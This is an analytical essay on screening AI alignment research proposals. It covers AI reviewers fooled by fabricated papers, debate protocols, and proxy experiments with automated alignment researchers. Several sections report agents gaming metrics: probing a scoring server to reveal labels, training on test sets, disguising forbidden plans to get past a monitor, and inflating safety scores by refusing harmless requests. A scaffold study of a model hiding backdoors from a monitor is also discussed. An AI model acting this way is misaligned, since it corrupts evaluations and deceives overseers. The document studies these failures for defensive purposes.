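An objection doesn't help screen proposals unless it affects the decision. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the results and presented them persuasively, for example by exaggerating gains or choosing flattering comparisons. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. The team set the pass mark so that the panel would accept about 32% of real submissions, to match the acceptance rate of a leading conference.

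At that mark, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on presentation style. At a slightly lower mark, it accepted between 49% and 82%. So the panel was at least as likely to accept a fabricated paper as a real submission.

At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, and most of these concerns came from o3. But o3 still gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had raised concerns about. The rate for o4-mini was 50% to 100%, but this figure is much less reliable because o4-mini raised concerns about so few papers.

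Jiang and colleagues added a check for fabrication to the review and tested it on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. With this check, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. When detection was its only task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. The other two models did about as well as chance with either method.

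This test was hard because the reviewers could not run code or ask for data, and nobody can refute a consistent set of invented results just by reading it. The models are also old now, and no human reviewers judged the same papers for comparison. A proposal has fewer results to invent, although its author could still make up a pilot study or misdescribe earlier work.

When screening proposals, an AI critic's objections may be more informative than its scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes another experiment, on 133 papers, in which damaging a paper's soundness did not change automated reviewers' scores significantly more than superficial edits did. Nguyen and colleagues paired highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, and GPT-5.5 raised more objections to the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. But the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have known something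 about their reception. It also raised an average of 16 objections to the good papers and 22 to the weak ones, so a long list doesn't mean that a paper is bad.

### Style and wording

AI reviewers also respond to how a text sounds. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written conference papers with AI-written papers on the same topics. To save time, the research agent that wrote the AI papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The AI reviewer still preferred the AI paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. Human annotators, however, preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%, though they looked at only 15 of the pairs with the largest gaps in score.

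Part of the preference seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance mark of 6. Human papers, but not AI-written ones, also tended to score lower when their abstracts used more negative words, for instance to discuss risks or attacks. If the same bias affects proposals, it would be a particular problem for alignment, where many of the best proposals explain how something could go badly wrong.

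Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, reworded only the abstracts of papers and had seven AI reviewers score the papers again. Papers with low original scores tended to gain, while those with high scores tended to lose. Average scores mostly fell slightly, but because they combine these gains and losses, the drop may not mean that the reviewers saw through the changes.

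The team concludes that reviewers are easier to sway on weak papers, but regression to the mean could explain much of this pattern. If part of a score depends arbitrarily on wording, a paper with a low score has probably been unlucky, and almost any rewording will tend to raise its score. The team made sure that identical text always received the same score, but this doesn't remove luck that comes from the wording.

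Under either explanation, an author can try several versions and submit the one that scores best. Testing only one rewording missed more than half of the papers whose scores a different rewording could raise. A developer who generates eighty drafts and keeps the highest-scoring ones may unintentionally select for wording that happens to score well.

### Critics from different model families

A critic built on the same model as the author may miss the same errors. If the model wrote a false step because its training made that step seem plausible, the step will probably seem plausible to the critic too. Telling the critic to be harsh may make it check more carefully, but doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

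Different models find different errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together caught 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best one. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, compared with 71 for the best one, while running the same model three times found nothing new. But checking the comments from several models takes a lot of work. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and the eleven systems he ranked made 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

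Combining models doesn't always work better than prompting the best one well. Skepthical combines models from three companies, but GPT-5.5 alone, with concise instructions, came within two percentage points of it in both fields. Using a critic from a different model family doesn't remove every bias either. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers in Li and colleagues' study, and reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini also preferred them to the human papers.

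None of these experiments measures shared blind spots directly. Models plant errors on instruction, so the benchmarks mostly leave out errors that a model would make unknowingly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may lean towards mistakes that language models detect easily. Using a critic from a second model family is still a sensible precaution, because it costs little to run and can hardly share more of the author's blind spots than a critic that uses the same model as the author.

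### What to require of an objection

The evidence supports requiring critics to quote the step that fails, explain how the failure affects the conclusion and state what would rebut the objection. In the scaffold example, the critic would quote the descriptions of the two conditions and explain that the experiment can't measure the value of the settings if attackers already have them. The author could rebut this by listing important settings that the specification leaves out. If a critic can't say what would rebut an objection, the objection may still be right, but a person should treat it as an opinion about the proposal, not a demonstrated flaw.

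If a tool can check an objection, the screen should run that tool every time, because Claude Code often didn't use the tools available to it. Telling models to verify claims also helps, but isn't enough on its own. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), this raised the share of errors that two older models detected from 12% to 22%.

A confirmed serious flaw should block the proposal until the author fixes it, whatever overall score the critic gave. Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar rule for integrity concerns, under which only a senior reviewer can override the block. An unconfirmed objection should not count against a proposal, since critics raise so many against good work. The critic should rank its objections by how much damage they would do, so that the reviewer can stop after checking the first few.

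When sound proposals are rare, surviving an AI critic is weak evidence that a proposal is sound, as is surviving a breaker. Critics are weakest at noticing what a proposal leaves out and judging whether its question matters, so reviewers should spend the time critics save them on those two tasks.

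## Debate before a weaker judge

When an AI critic raises objections, nobody has to answer them, so the reviewer must check each one alone. Debate adds a second AI system that argues back. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each system only for beating its opponent.

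Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Alice supports her answer with several claims, Bob attacks the one he thinks is weakest, and Alice defends it with smaller claims. They repeat this until they reach a statement the judge can check. Bob could have attacked anything, so if he loses on the point he chose, the rest of Alice's case is probably sound. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals but can see who won the game.

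In theory, a judge can settle an enormous question with a few checks. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he names, and after a hundred rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. But Bob can name the wrong half only if he can count the primes himself. The original theory gives both sides unlimited computing power.

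Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a simple network that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it did not. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge is genuine.

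### A debate about one proposal

Suppose a funder asks whether to pay for the scaffold study, in which a model hides backdoors in code with and without transcripts of its earlier work, and Alice argues for funding it while Bob argues against. Alice says the transcripts would reveal delays caused by the monitor, so the study would show whether such clues help an attacker. Bob replies that the transcripts don't record delays. Alice points out that every message has a time stamp. Bob answers that the logging software rounds the stamps to the nearest minute, while the delays last a few seconds. The judge can settle this by opening a sample transcript, without knowing anything about AI control.

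If the stamps are rounded, Bob wins, but a team could fix the problem by changing one setting. The funder would have to tell the judge to ignore flaws that are this easy to fix, as TASTE's researchers did, or Bob could defeat almost any proposal. If the stamps are exact, Alice wins, and the judge has some reason to think that Bob had no better objection. That inference depends on Bob's skill, because a weak debater might have missed a fatal flaw and attacked the time stamps instead.

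### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. They had run debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

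Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. Bob has good independent evidence that her conclusion is wrong, but he doesn't know which step is false. If he challenges one at random, it will be true 99% of the time, and Alice will defend it successfully. A check that finds nothing wrong multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The judge would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance of finding the error. If ten steps were false, checking ten would find at least one of them about 67% of the time. So spot checks work well for arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong, but not for those that a single mistake can ruin.

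Bob can't win just by insisting that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument of 100 steps. This problem could arise with a long argument that some training scheme will produce an honest model. Bob might know that a model that merely predicts its evaluators' answers would do equally well in training, so some step must be wrong, but he may be unable to say which.

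### Two theoretical replies

One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that Bob can then read every step and name one that is wrong, so the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, Bob does 100 checks and the judge does one. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do much work. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

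The guarantee holds only if Alice can write down a complete argument that people could check with enough time. Both debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Where people disagree, Alice predicts how many would agree with her. In one example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a particular study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

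With such uncertain judgements, small errors can add up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes that if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most a small amount, the conclusion shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*². Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The team's computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but the theorem is better evidence of how the number of judgements grows than of how many a real debate would need.

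Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only gives their probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim and earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she named. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

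In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. Those estimates are consistent with rejecting the conclusion. Alice has to show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a true step, Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. Under the original rules, she would have won that debate.

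The paper proves that an honest Alice can earn a positive reward on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is *stable*. It also proves that a dishonest Alice can't earn much on average against a suitable Bob, even if her argument is unstable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them find this has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because if exactly one step always fails, each step can have only a 1% chance of error and the conclusion will still certainly be wrong.

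Rejecting unstable arguments produces false negatives rather than false positives, which is safer, but it could rule out sound proposals that depend on a long chain of necessary assumptions. The guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This is about a billion for ten subclaims, so a long argument would need several rounds with only a few subclaims each. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

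### What the experiments found

After the physics debates, researchers tested debate on reading-comprehension questions. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates in which the judge could ask questions but couldn't read the story. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found a similar benefit from training models to win debates.

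In these successful experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, much as the debaters in the digit experiment could reveal a pixel. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters had no such extra information, and found that judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered alone. Screening proposals is closer to this second case, since the judge can read the whole proposal and the debaters' only advantage is that they can reason about it better.

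In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also gave the debaters no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants were not experts, and each took part in one session. They chose the statement they thought was true before and after the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants instead faced a *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

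The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after. The AI judges in it had no beliefs planted in their instructions.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
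| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but they started below chance and didn't end far above it. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 at the start and 53 at the end. With so few people, the final score could be the result of guessing, and its nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The result is decent evidence that debate weakens false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads individuals to the truth. Voting looks more useful. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

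The effect of debate on AI judges depended on the model. Debate helped GPT-5.2 and badly misled the small Gemma model. Sonnet 4 also did worse, but its decline could be chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate slightly strengthened whichever belief Sonnet 4 had, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs, which raised its accuracy in those cases from 4% to 20%. A laboratory that wants to replace human judges with a model would have to test that model first.

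Debate may also make training against a weak judge safer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge scored the answers alone, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the answers, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the model recovered 45% of the performance gap, a measure of how close weak supervision comes to full supervision. But the critic could also learn to fool the judge unless the developers constrained it. Researchers could tell that the judge was being fooled because they could check the mathematical answers, which nobody could do for a debate about which research direction to fund.

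Judges will probably need more help as debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but success fell in all four games as the model grew stronger.

### When one side is far more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charity donations. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, experts could match an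 AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, whereas debate sets two equally capable AI systems against each other, so AI's general advantage in persuasion should largely cancel out. The study did not test whether the false side is more persuasive than the true side, so it doesn't show that liars would win a judged debate.

The evidence gives more reason for caution about consultancy, where a funder questions a model about its own proposal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The persuasion results also suggest that a human expert would make a poor opponent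 for an AI debater unless both had the same limits on speed and length. Such limits make it harder to overwhelm a judge with information, but they could hurt the honest side if refuting a false claim takes much longer than making it.

### Why research proposals fit the protocol badly

The debate about time stamps ended with something the judge could look up. Bob could have raised a better objection, one Opus 4.6 itself had identified, that a real schemer would gather clues gradually. Alice could have replied by pointing to the live variant of the experiment. Alice and Bob would then have had to argue about how closely a few weeks in a live scaffold resemble months of real use, and no document would settle that. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming. They think splitting up a question still helps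 if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Some expert knowledge is also hard to express as steps of an argument. A researcher who has seen twenty similar projects fail may be right to doubt the next one without being able to say which assumption is false. An AI debater with such knowledge would struggle to win with it, because the judge hasn't seen those projects.

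A proof fails if any necessary step is false, but the case for a proposal usually combines several uncertain reasons. Suppose the odds that a proposal is sound start at 1 to 4, and three independent reasons each double them, bringing them to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If Bob refutes one reason completely, the odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. The proposal may still be worth funding, but under the original rules Bob can win by exposing one flawed argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. The judge would then have to decide whether a reason should double the odds or raise them by half, which is much harder than deciding whether a time stamp is rounded.

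Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other, such as findings that share an assumption. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because Bob's probabilities can take this dependence into account. But it still needs a predetermined rule for combining the answers to the subclaims into a verdict on the main claim. A funder rarely has such a rule for deciding whether a two-year project is worth its cost.

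Sometimes the honest answer will be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, but they warn that debate becomes useless if admitting ignorance always wins. It could win very often in debates about how future models will behave.

A funder should therefore pay as much attention to the claim a debate ends on as to who wins. If someone can look up or test that claim, the verdict is worth acting on once they have done so. When the claim is a forecast about models that nobody has built, the verdict is only the judge's opinion, but the funder has at least learned which forecast the proposal depends on.

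## What small experiments can and cannot show

Researchers can test some of the claims that debates end on, but often only in a setting much smaller than the one they care about. Such a proxy experiment supports a research direction only if three assumptions hold. The small setting has to share the feature that makes the real problem hard. A method must not be able to raise its score without doing what the researchers want. And the result has to hold for larger models and different data.

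The scaffold study's attacker isn't a real schemer, so the study assumes that its result would carry over to one. It also assumes that its score doesn't reflect a quirk in one monitor and that its result will hold for next year's models. Any of these assumptions could be false. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all three would be true only about half the time.

Small experiments sometimes predict large ones well. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) defines a good proxy as one whose improvements reliably predict improvements in the large model, so the absolute scores don't have to match. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes models of 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on a range of datasets. Changing the data generally affected both sizes similarly, although the small models used 175 times less computing power.

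How well a small run predicts a large one depends on its training settings, though. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model, the dataset rankings from small and large models had a correlation below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rates improved the match on nearly every measure. All this work compares training data, and alignment methods may be harder to test this way because they can depend on abilities that a small model lacks.

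### The weak-to-strong experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the place of people and teaches a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine automated alignment researchers (AARs) running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. In the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. The AARs looked for ways to make the student more accurate than its teacher by training it on these labels.

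The measure of success was *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "student" is the student's score after learning from the teacher, "weak" is the teacher's score, and "ceiling" is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. EleutherAI, a research group that has also studied this problem, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0.

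Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could submit an unlimited number of attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test data into data for choosing between methods, so the top score is partly due to luck across many attempts.

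The agents also succeeded with many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Some of the agents' methods were unusual. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model internally grouped similar texts. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of their predictions were wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate. But a screen based on their expectations would have rejected some directions that worked.

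Screening Claude's written ideas might not have worked well either. In development runs, the team had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas before the agents started, and the agents then made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing time instead of changing direction after the first bad results, as they otherwise would have. The team did not repeat this comparison at full scale.

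### Where the methods stopped working

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

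That second method relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before any training, and those guesses were much less accurate on code. The assumption that failed was that the strong model's first guesses would be useful on the code task, as they were on the chat task.

Much the same thing seems to have happened when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels. It raised the score on a test of which replies people find helpful by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they made the model choose A or B in a single step without reasoning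 first.

Anthropic's summary calls the method that failed in production the agents' most effective, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97. The failure is weak evidence about whether the best method would work in production, because nobody reports having tried that method there.

The comparison with human supervision also depends on a similarity that no score in this study can measure. A small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's, and a four-billion-parameter student probably isn't trying to mislead its teacher. The researchers could calculate PGR only because they had the right answers. They wouldn't know the ceiling for a system more capable than any person.

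### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem, so the metric failed in these cases. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Others ran the code against tests.

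Agents also exploited the scoring server. They could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Some tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of a training run), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They had set aside harder problems to test whether methods generalised, but the shortcuts in the mathematics and code data worked on those too. They disqualified the entries they caught and ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to game. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes similar behaviour in PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve a small model's benchmark score. Some trained on the test set, and some downloaded a model that somebody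 else had already trained to follow instructions.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study with much stronger checks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one alignment failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The ten failures included sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, power seeking and hallucination. The agents tried to fix them in models with two to seven billion parameters.

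Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent's method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark to earn more than zero. A monitor read each method's code before the code ran, and the agents never saw the test questions.

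The team also used tests that the agents didn't optimise for, including a hidden benchmark for each failure and Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does. They ran the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger as well.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also kept their gains on larger models, and models trained with them behaved better in almost all the audits.

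For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upward. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the core mechanism of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, so the human idea may have lost mainly because the researchers could not test and revise it.

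Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research trajectories (2.4%) and excluded them from the reported results. In 26 cases, an agent reran an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might miss more cheating by a different model.

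The metric still had some gaps. The check on general ability rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear, which took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and for five of the failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops could be partly noise, but a drop with every method suggests that some of the loss is real.

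A model can also look safe by refusing requests. A week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model measured ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, partly by refusing harmless requests, while the best valid submission got 22. The team had anticipated such refusals and added a check for them, which 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed.

### A test on a frontier model

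Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

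This result is much better evidence about scale than any result on a two-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about the metric, because the same kind of audit guided the search and produced the final score. It covers only ten failures, and the team did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer couldn't conclude from it that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of alignment training.

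### Why one set of methods transferred better

No experiment compares the two studies directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The best-supported explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When the team gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On a second benchmark the method closed 2% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12%. Three more teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. The weak-to-strong agents also did their main search on one kind of task.

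The methods may also have depended on different properties of the model. Most of Chen and colleagues' methods used the model's own outputs as training data. The deception method needs a model that answers honestly when it isn't pressured to lie, which a larger model will probably do too. The weak-to-strong methods that failed needed a model whose judgments about the task were already accurate before training, and neither the code task nor the production test had one.

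Some of the difference may come from how hard the tests were. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that involved the same mechanism as the visible ones. They count lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and would not expect a fix for one to fix the other. Moving from chat replies to code is a bigger change than moving from their visible benchmarks to their hidden ones. Beating an untrained model is also easier than recovering most of a performance gap.

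Even using several benchmarks stops being informative at some point. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took valid methods with different benchmark ranks and audited each with Petri. The table gives the audit scores, from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
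| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they had only four methods for each failure, and the small models may have had no room to get safer. If the pattern is real, a funder should use a small experiment to eliminate the worse methods but not rely on it to pick the best.

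### Whether agents need different starting points

A laboratory that tests many directions at once also has to keep them different. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

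Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from starting with a human idea. Thirty runs that did so performed about as well as thirty that didn't. On jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea, which made the search more varied at first. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better.

Other evidence is mixed too. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with more diverse ideas did better on a benchmark of machine learning tasks. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that models' ideas cluster in narrow regions and suggests that adding agents may not solve this.

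Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so part of the difference between the teams could be luck. Another possible explanation is that diversity matters less when the literature already contains a good approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and it worked. The published weak-to-strong methods reached only 0.23, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches. If this explanation is right, varied starting points help most on problems where a funder has the least idea what will work.

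Asking for novelty is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that a model judged surprising, the winning method was much safer in audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy.

### Designing a test that can end a direction

A small experiment is most useful if failing it is a good reason to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction has a 14% chance of being sound, and that 90% of sound directions and 30% of unsound ones pass the test. Failing lowers the chance to about 2%, which is low enough to end most projects, while passing raises it only to about 33%.

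If only half the sound directions pass because the small model lacks an ability they need, a failure lowers the chance that a direction is sound only from 14% to 10%. This is a real problem for tests on small models. Wen and colleagues found that directions involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed in their small-model tests, but they think these might work on more capable models.

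A small experiment should test something that must be true at any scale for the direction to work. When left to plan their own work, Wen and colleagues' agents often ran a quick experiment on an idea's main hypothesis and trained a model only if the hypothesis held. Before trying the label-correcting method on Sonnet 4, for example, someone could have checked whether the base model's preferences matched people's on a few hundred comparisons. This check needs no training, and it would have shown that the match the method mainly relies on was missing, at least with that way of asking the model.

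In the scaffold study, the team should run the condition with the exact settings first, since a negative result there could end the project. But that result might occur only because the attacker is too weak to use what it knows. To check, the team could give the attacker something that ought to help, such as a list of files the monitor never reads. If it still does no better, the team can't use the negative result to judge the direction.

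The evidence from both AAR studies favours measuring success on several benchmarks, keeping at least one hidden from whoever develops the method, and measuring the easiest way to cheat, such as refusing every request. If the team repeatedly checks its results on the hidden benchmark, it will start optimising for that one too. Chen and colleagues' agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its results, so they could not change the explanation afterwards. A funder could ask for a similar description that also states which result would end the project.

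To test transfer, the team should use at least two model sizes and one dataset that lacks whatever the method seems to exploit. An effect that shrinks as the model grows is a bad sign even if every result is positive.

### Directions with no cheap test

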